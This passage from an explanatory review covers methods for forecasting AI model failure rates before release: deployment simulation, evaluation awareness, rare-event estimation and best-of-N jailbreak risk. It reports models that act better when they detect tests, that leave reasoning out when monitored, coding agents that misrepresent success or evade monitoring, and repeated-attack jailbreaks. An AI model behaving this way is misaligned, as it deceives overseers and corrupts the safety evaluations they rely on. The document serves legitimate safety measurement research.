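| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, after release but before the outcomes were known | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

One of the mistakes was copying GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting this number accounts for the whole change from 0.20 to 0.66. Williams and colleagues advise against treating the final 0.047 as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts from before the release, which a developer would have had to rely on, didn't clearly beat either rival.

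Challenging Prompts was also a weak baseline for predicting rates. Its results are shares of difficult prompts, so Williams and colleagues had to convert them into rates in real use. For each category, they fitted a line with two free parameters to data from three earlier models.

For each category, a developer can use the higher of the simulation's estimate and the previous model's rate. For GPT-5.4, this would have reduced the largest underestimate from a factor of 21 to about 3.5. This rule relies on hindsight, however, so it would need testing on later releases.

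### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users open their conversations differently with the new model, or because the simulated model behaves differently from the released one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on openings from its own real conversations. Write A for its simulated failure rate on GPT-5.2's openings, B for its simulated rate on its own openings, and C for its rate in real use. Then

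A / C = (A / B) × (B / C).

A and B use the same model and simulation, so A/B measures the effect of the openings. B and C use the same model and source of openings, so B/C measures the effect of the simulation. The two effects can partly cancel each other out. For example, if the older openings raise the rate by 50% and the simulation halves it, the forecast is only 25% too low.

The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. If it had reproduced ChatGPT perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replies and ChatGPT's own, which they have since fixed.

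The least accurate assumption was that the tested system behaves like the released one. A larger sample or reweighting the conversations would not have corrected for this. Suppose a developer had found two cases of calculator hacking in 100,000 simulated replies, close to the forecast rate of 1.7 per 100,000. The 95% upper bound would be 6.3 per 100,000. The rate in use was 35.2 per 100,000, far above that bound, which accounts only for sampling error.

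The shift in openings was milder but not negligible. If the same model fails 2.5 times as often on one set of openings as on another, some openings must be at least 2.5 times as likely in one set as in the other. This was also a favourable case, because the two models were released about three months apart in the same product. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work if a model's capabilities changed suddenly.

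Even a few weeks between sampling and release can affect how well an estimate holds. For many categories, the failure rate varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next. Changes that OpenAI made to the system prompt may explain part of this variation. Williams and colleagues sampled conversation openings from a long period to get broad coverage, but now think that using only the most recent ones might have worked better.

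#### How large a margin would have been enough?

A developer could multiply each forecast by a safety margin, using conformal prediction to choose the margin from past errors. With 20 past errors, a margin that covers a new category with 90% probability equals the second-largest underestimate, which was a factor of about 3.5 for GPT-5.4. A 95% probability requires a margin as large as the worst underestimate, a factor of 21.

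This reasoning assumes that the new category's error comes from the same distribution as the 20 old ones. Since OpenAI has fixed one source of error, 21 may now be too cautious. But all 20 errors come from a single release, and a problem in the next release could affect many categories at once.

#### Conversations that use tools

Simulation is harder when the model uses tools, because the result of a tool call depends on things outside the conversation, such as files or websites. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI employees.

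In a test of realism, a judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. With a basic imitation of the tools, it wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. The share rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, when the model imitating the tools could also consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. This test measures how real the sessions look to one judge, and a model inside the session might notice other clues.

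### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's conversation records. To see how much auditors could learn without them, Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The volunteers in WildChat got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their chats published.

Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, versus 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data, a difference too large to be chance. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. They can therefore show roughly which failures are common, but they often get a comparison between two models wrong.

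Auditors usually can't see a model's private reasoning. OpenAI's graders use it to detect misleading behaviour, for instance when the model writes in its reasoning that a claim is false and then presents it as true. Without the reasoning, the average error for categories of misleading behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

A 2.44-fold error is small given that the conversations were two years old and came from much weaker models. But WildChat users were talking to ChatGPT, and the study used their conversations to test only OpenAI's models. Williams and colleagues say it's unclear whether WildChat would predict failures of other companies' models equally well. They also limit their conclusion to ordinary chat.

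Outsiders can also measure failures directly once a model is in use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from a public collection and some from the research group Transluce's own work. About 2% of the sessions contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% contained a severe attempt to evade monitoring. Rates like these could be used to check a developer's forecasts for the same kind of work.

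### Do models behave the same way in tests and in use?

A model that recognises it is being tested (known as evaluation awareness) may behave differently. Replaying real conversations should reduce evaluation awareness, since the messages come from people who weren't running a test.

Williams and colleagues measured it for GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each conversation and judged whether it was a test. A monitor checked the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which examines whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Another monitor looked for "metagaming", which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario.

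| Measure | Real use | Ordinary alignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy judges the conversation to be a test | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions being in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 62–76% |

The rates for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates for real use on all three measures. The judging copy identified tests of ability, such as mathematics problems, just as easily as it identified the alignment tests. It relied largely on obvious signs like exam-style questions. Many of its mistakes on real conversations involved users who were trying out the model or asking for homework help.

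These results are reassuring for simulated chat with GPT-5.2, but they don't establish how a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Later studies have found effects in both directions.

#### Tests that make models look worse

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models acted in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. The test, Respecting Warnings, checks whether an agent heeds a warning it encounters during a task. All six did worse in the test. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs and in 5% to 23% of real cases.

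The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, it succeeded in 22.8%, possibly because it ignored genuine warnings that it mistook for tricks.

A correlation like this could arise if the harder tasks were also more confusing, so Hsu and Arnesen changed what they told the models. Saying only that the agent was being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the right objective raised the success rate substantially and naming a wrong one lowered it. Infobae notes that the test cases were only approximately paired with real ones, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

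OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better scores on the test also tended to do better in real use. A developer could use such a test to choose between two models and still greatly misjudge how often either will fail.

#### Tests that make models look better

A small experiment with another company's models found the opposite effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

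If a gap of this size also applied to harmful replies in chat, the model would fail about 4.9 times as often (34/7) in conversations that didn't look like tests. The 0.57% upper bound from 520 conversations with no harmful replies would then rise to about 2.8% for real use.

The effect also varies between models and topics. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which researchers told ten models to follow a rule that conflicted with a value such as sympathy. The models followed the rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers. The average difference ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model, so we can't apply one model's correction factor to another.

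Companies often report that a model recognised it was being tested without reporting how this affected its behaviour. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during behavioural audits, it found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives hardly any estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, readers know that the audit results may be biased but can't correct for the bias.

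#### Awareness that leaves no written trace

Two of the three measures that Williams and colleagues used depend on the model's written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that several properties that make monitoring that reasoning possible are weakening. The technical paper behind the report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

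The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports some of the institute's figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although this was hard to sustain over very long texts. The institute has no figures on how often models leave content out without being told to.

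In 96% of runs in one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It may not have acted on that thought. But if a model does this in almost every run, testers can't get an unbiased failure rate by discarding those runs, because too few would remain.

A fall in how often models mention being tested is also hard to interpret. The testing organisation Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. GPT-5.6 Sol may have detected tests less often, or it may have mentioned them less often when it did.

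The same problem affects failure rates. For example, the graders in the deployment simulation use a model's written reasoning to detect fabricated facts. If a new model writes down less of its reasoning, the graders could flag fewer failures even though the model misleads users just as often. Comparing the estimates with failure rates after release wouldn't reveal this, because the graders would miss the same kinds of failures in real conversations.

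### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI now uses deployment simulation in its safety reviews. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* describes it as a complement to targeted tests and attacks by human testers. The company has kept its fixed tests, and its October 2026 safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, still has a section on challenging prompts.

The April 2026 report on GPT-5.5 included failure rates on traffic resembling real use. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, read them as showing more overconfident answers and more cases of pretending to be human, but far fewer invented tool results. The changes seemed to cancel out overall when compared with the resampled baseline, which is the fairer comparison if the simulation shifts the rates, as it did for GPT-5.4.

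OpenAI suggested that some of the increases might be false alarms by the grader. thezvi replied that a developer who hasn't had time to investigate should assume the worst case. This is the right rule for a risk bound, because a developer can subtract false alarms only after measuring how common they are.

OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff to test GPT-6 Astra. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that the model drew about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. But in other tests, Astra sometimes wrote much less reasoning when told that someone was monitoring it, so some of the reduction in flags could come from failures that were harder to see. A ratio between two models' simulated results is also harder to check after release than a forecast rate, because both models would have to do comparable work in real use.

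Models have continued to get better at recognising tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects later versions to be aware of every test unless OpenAI changes course. OpenAI now says that models can recognise deployment simulations as well as fixed tests, because the simulated tool responses can contain inconsistencies. The low awareness measured for GPT-5.2 may not hold for these newer models, and OpenAI says it has to keep checking that simulated results predict behaviour in live use.

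## Can failures too rare to appear in the sample be forecast?

To bound a risk at one in a million by testing alone, a developer needs about three million conversations without a failure. Forecasting methods are meant to work with far fewer. They measure how close each tested query came to a failure, then assume the same pattern continues among untested queries. The main experiments with these methods use single queries rather than multi-turn conversations.

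### What single-query risk adds to a pass-or-fail label

Suppose a model gives one harmless reply to each of 1,000 queries. We would expect this result whether each query's risk of a harmful reply was one in a billion or one in 100,000, because even at the higher risk the chance of no failures is 99%. Measuring each query's risk can distinguish the two cases, which pass-or-fail labels can't do, and also shows which queries came closest to failing.

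Measuring these risks by sampling many replies to each query takes a lot of compute, so Jones and colleagues mostly used a shortcut. For each harmful question, they wrote one sentence that answers it and multiplied the model's probabilities for the successive tokens of that sentence. This takes a single pass through the model and works for probabilities far too small to estimate by sampling. However, it leaves out every other way of giving the same answer, so it understates the chance of a harmful reply.

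They also measured the probability of the sentence's key word, given the words before it. This probability is usually much higher, but an attacker could exploit it only on a service that lets users write the start of the model's reply.

### A line through the ten highest risks

The forecast starts by converting each single-query risk p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

A risk of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in 10,000 has −2.22 and 50% has 0.37. Scores can take any value, so any score the forecast produces converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

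Next, the developer ranks the tested queries. In a sample of 1,000, the riskiest query marks the top 0.1% and the tenth riskiest marks the top 1%. Let S be the share of queries that score at least ψ. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest scores,

ln S = aψ + b,

where a is negative because fewer queries reach the higher scores. Let ψ(n) be the score that one query in n reaches. S is then 1/n, so −ln n = aψ(n) + b, and therefore

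ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a.

The forecast risk of the worst of n queries is exp(−e^(−ψ(n))). The published formula has ln n − b instead of ln n + b, which appears to be a slip because the minus sign doesn't follow from the previous line.

A simple example uses two points instead of ten. If the risk is one in a million (10⁻⁶) at the top 1% of queries and one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) at the top 0.1%, a tenfold increase in n shrinks the exponent by a third. If the scores follow a straight line, every further tenfold increase shrinks the exponent by a third of its current value.

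| Number of queries (n) | Risk that one query in n reaches | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.22% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

In this example, a is −5.68 and b is −19.5. With the sign as published, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 99.6% instead of 1.7%.

Extending the line magnifies small errors in the measured risks. If the risk at the top 0.1% were one in 3,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 6.8%. If it were one in 30,000, the forecast would be 0.32%. A tenfold difference in the starting risk becomes a 21-fold difference in the forecast.

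The case for a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three families of distributions. For the Gumbel family, ln S is nearly a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues expect this family to apply partly by analogy with training, where a model's error falls along a similar curve as developers add computing power. The analogy is suggestive but proves nothing about risks, so the method has to be judged by how well it performs in tests.

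The forecast is also not an upper bound, because even if the line is exactly right, n queries have a 63% chance of including at least one with a risk above the forecast. To find a level that the worst of 100,000 queries has a 5% chance of exceeding, the developer would have to read the line at two million queries, which gives 8.9% in the example. That figure doesn't account for error in the line itself, and Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to later work.

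A falling line also implies that the worst-query risk approaches 100% as n grows. The method therefore can't detect a ceiling below 100%, such as one created by a filter that always blocks a certain kind of reply.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that doesn't refuse harmful requests wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The largest forecast covered 900 times as many queries as the sample it was based on.

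The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of 47 (1.67 orders of magnitude). If both figures describe the same set of forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The average error fell from a factor of about 105 with 100 queries to about 22 with 1,000.

For comparison, they also fitted a normal curve to all the scores, which assumes that −ln p is log-normally distributed. With this fit, typical queries determine the forecast for extreme ones. The table gives the average errors as factors.

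| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
| Share of queries with a risk above a threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply | 19 | 330 |

The line underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. A perfectly accurate line would do so 63% of the time, for the reason given above, so the fitted lines tended to be too high. This is the safer direction, because an underestimate gives false reassurance, but a developer relying on one forecast would still have had about a one-in-three chance of underestimating the risk.

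The last row of the table shows the aggregate risk. In the worked example with 100,000 queries, it is roughly 10%, although the riskiest query has a forecast risk of 1.7%.

In a smaller test that came closer to measuring real harm, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether each reply contained the key word. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, while repeating the highest risk in the sample was off by a factor of about three. When the worst-query risk was below 50% in the sample but above 50% in the larger set, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time. However, with 100 replies per query, this test can detect only risks of around 1% or more, so the forecasts did not have to extrapolate as far.

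Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide which of two models should write attack queries on a fixed budget. They picked the better model in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. The forecasts were more reliable for large differences, with accuracy rising to 79% when the two worst-query risks differed by more than a factor of 100.

All these results depend on test and deployment queries coming from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues assumed that they do, and this was true in their misuse experiments because they split one pool of queries into test and deployment sets. They didn't study distribution shift, and they warn that attackers may adapt to the model. Their method therefore forecasts only what happens when people send many more queries of the same kind.

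### Measuring rare replies with an unsafe copy

The fixed sentences were a stand-in for the real quantity of interest, the chance of any harmful reply. Angell and colleagues made it cheaper to estimate that chance directly, using a standard technique called importance sampling. They adjust the model's internal activity to create a less safe version, draw replies from it and correct for the change. If M(m) is the tested model's probability of reply m, M′(m) is the unsafe version's probability and J(m) is 1 for a harmful reply, the estimate from k replies is

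(1/k) × Σ [ M(mᵢ) / M′(mᵢ) ] × J(mᵢ).

Suppose half of the unsafe version's replies are harmful, and each harmful reply is 5,000 times as likely to come from the unsafe version as from the tested model. The tested model's estimated risk of giving a harmful reply is then 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 replies from the unsafe version would include about 250 harmful ones, while 500 replies from the tested model would have a 95% chance of including none.

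The unsafe version must be able to produce every harmful reply that the tested model can. If it produces some of them much less often than the tested model does, the estimate becomes erratic, because those replies seldom appear and carry very large weights when they do. Angell and colleagues therefore keep the two models similar, for instance by mixing their probabilities or letting the tested model finish a reply that the unsafe version began.

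On harmful queries, 1,000 weighted replies generally gave the same estimates as 10,000 direct ones. Across the tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than direct sampling. It requires access to the model's internals, so most outside auditors can't use it on commercial models. The judge's errors also carry over into the estimates.

Angell and colleagues suggest extending the method to conversations by having a simulated user write the later messages, but they haven't tested this. The weights for successive replies would multiply, making the combined weight more variable.

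### New wordings or new topics?

With a measured risk for each query, a developer can estimate the chance that a new set of queries will include a dangerous one. Let F(τ) be the share of tested queries with a risk of τ or less. If n new queries come independently from the same distribution, the chance that at least one has a risk above τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

Angell and colleagues tested this formula on the 7,725 rewrites from their study of wording, 25 versions of each of 309 harmful questions. They put a random 30% in a test set and treated the other 70% as deployment queries. The predictions matched the results well, and the researchers conclude that the estimates can predict risk on "unseen queries".

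The deployment queries were new only in their wording. With a random split, the chance that all 25 versions of a given question end up on the same side is about one in 7,500, so there is a 96% chance that all 309 questions had versions on both sides. The experiment shows that seven or eight wordings of a question, together with similar samples for 308 other questions, predict the risks of the remaining wordings as a group. It provides no evidence about a question on a new topic. To test that, the researchers would have had to assign whole questions, or whole topics, to one side of the split.

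The formula also doesn't extrapolate beyond the tested risks, because Angell and colleagues use the observed shares directly rather than a fitted line. Above the highest risk in the sample, F(τ) is 1, so the formula gives a zero chance of anything worse, however many queries people send. Angell and colleagues' efficient estimates could supply the scores for the line that Jones and colleagues fit. This would replace the fixed sentences but keep the assumption about the tail.

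### Events as rare as one in a billion

Angell and colleagues could check their estimates only down to risks of about one in 10,000, because direct sampling gives no reliable comparison below that. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) extended importance sampling to far rarer events. They train a copy of the model to produce the event more often, rather than adjusting the model's internal activity. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original, and the training procedure strengthens it when the importance weights become too uneven.

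Suppose the copy produces the event half the time and raises the probability of every version of it by the same factor. An estimate from 128 samples then has a relative standard error of 8.8%. For a one-in-a-billion event, direct sampling would need 128 billion samples to be equally precise.

Real copies don't raise all versions equally, so Yang and colleagues needed events whose true probabilities they could calculate. Most of their 319 events were a chosen token appearing somewhere in a short text. At each position, the model gives the probability that the token comes next, so even a text without the token helps determine how often it would appear. This gave reliable reference values for probabilities as low as one in a billion.

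They tested the method on GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and on Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion. For 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million, 95% of estimates from 128 samples were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability on average. For GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in ten million, the method, including training, was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling.

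The advantage was smaller on the larger model and for more complex events. The method needed about 1,400 samples on Gemma-2 to reach an accuracy that took about 350 on GPT-2. When the event required three words in a fixed order, the method was at most 35 times as efficient as direct sampling after counting the compute used for training. For the most common of these events, which occurred in 0.26% of texts, training raised the method's compute to about 59 times that of direct sampling.

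The method estimates the risk of one fixed prompt, so it doesn't show whether other prompts are more dangerous. It also needs a training signal that rewards progress towards every important version of the event. If the event is the model producing a chosen word, the signal is that word's probability. But a harmful answer can take many forms, and a signal that covers only some of them can leave the rest out of the estimate.

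Suppose a failure can happen in two ways, the first with a probability of one in a billion and the second nine in a billion. The trained copy produces the first in half of its replies and the second in one reply per million. Nearly every set of 128 replies will contain only the first kind of failure, and the estimate will be about one in a billion, a tenth of the true risk. About one set in 7,800 will include the second kind and give an estimate about 7,000 times too high. The method is correct on average, but almost every estimate is too low, and the weights the developer sees look stable. Yang and colleagues warn that unobserved versions of an event can make the estimate unreliable even when its diagnostics look good.

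### Many attempts at the same request

Attackers can also resend a request repeatedly, with small changes, until the model complies. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SABER, a method for forecasting how many requests will succeed within N attempts.

SABER assumes that each request has a fixed chance θ of success per attempt, that attempts are independent, and that θ varies between requests according to a beta distribution. The share of requests that resist N attempts is the average of (1 − θ)ᴺ. Under a beta distribution, this share is approximately proportional to N^(−α) for large N, where α describes how many requests have a success chance close to zero. If A(n) is the share of requests that succeed within n attempts, then

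A(N) = 1 − (1 − A(n)) × (n/N)^α.

Suppose 40% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.6 × 0.1^0.4, or 76%. A simpler forecast that uses each request's observed success rate as its true rate would stay at about 40%, because it assigns zero chance of success to every request that failed in all 100 attempts. Such a request could still have a 1% chance of success per attempt.

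Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests with three kinds of attack, two models and two judges. It used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simpler forecast. SABER's forecast was too low in nine of the 12 combinations, though usually by less than three points. In the worst case, it predicted 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%.

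These tests extend the number of attempts only tenfold, and between 72% and 100% of requests succeeded within 1,000 attempts. They show that SABER works when most requests eventually succeed, but they don't include a model that almost never fails.

The beta distribution also assumes that every request has some chance of success, so the forecast always approaches 100% as N grows. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a filter may make some requests impossible to break, and provide a version in which the success rate levels off below 100%. That level is hard to estimate because a request with a one in 10,000 chance of success will almost always fail 100 times in a row, just as an impossible one would.

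The fitted values describe one set of requests, one kind of attack, one model and one judge. When Feng and colleagues fitted SABER to only 80 of the 159 requests, the average error rose slightly, from 1.7 to 2.1 points. But both halves came from the same benchmark, and the researchers caution that a different distribution of requests could change the fit and every forecast based on it.

### A kind of failure outside the sampled range

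A forecast of the tail can fail even if the test and deployment distributions are identical. In the example where the worst of 100,000 queries has a forecast risk of 1.7%, suppose that one query in 50,000 uses a trick that makes the model fail 90% of the time, and that all other queries follow the line exactly.

A sample of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing no query with the trick. The ten highest scores then all come from ordinary queries, and the line fits them perfectly. But 100,000 deployment queries have an 86% chance of including the trick, which raises the worst-query risk to 90%. The chance of at least one harmful reply across all the deployment queries is about 85%, while the forecast was roughly 10%.

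The developer could not have foreseen this from the sample. Extreme value theory describes what happens as samples grow without limit, but not how large a sample must be before the pattern settles. In this example, the highest scores come from ordinary queries in a sample of 1,000 but from the trick in a sample of a million. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. A sample of 10,000 queries would still miss the trick 82% of the time.

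The ordinary risk bound still holds here. If the sample of 1,000 queries produced no failures, the 95% upper bound on the average risk is 0.30%, and the trick adds only 0.0018% to that average. The bound is much looser than a forecast, but it doesn't depend on the assumption that the trick violates. Neither method can account for a trick that someone invents after release, because no sample from Q contains it.

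Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast after release as real queries arrive. This works well if risk rises gradually, because the highest observed risk approaches a dangerous level before many failures occur. With the trick, risk does not rise gradually. The first query that uses it arrives after about 50,000 queries on average, and the model fails on that query nine times out of ten.
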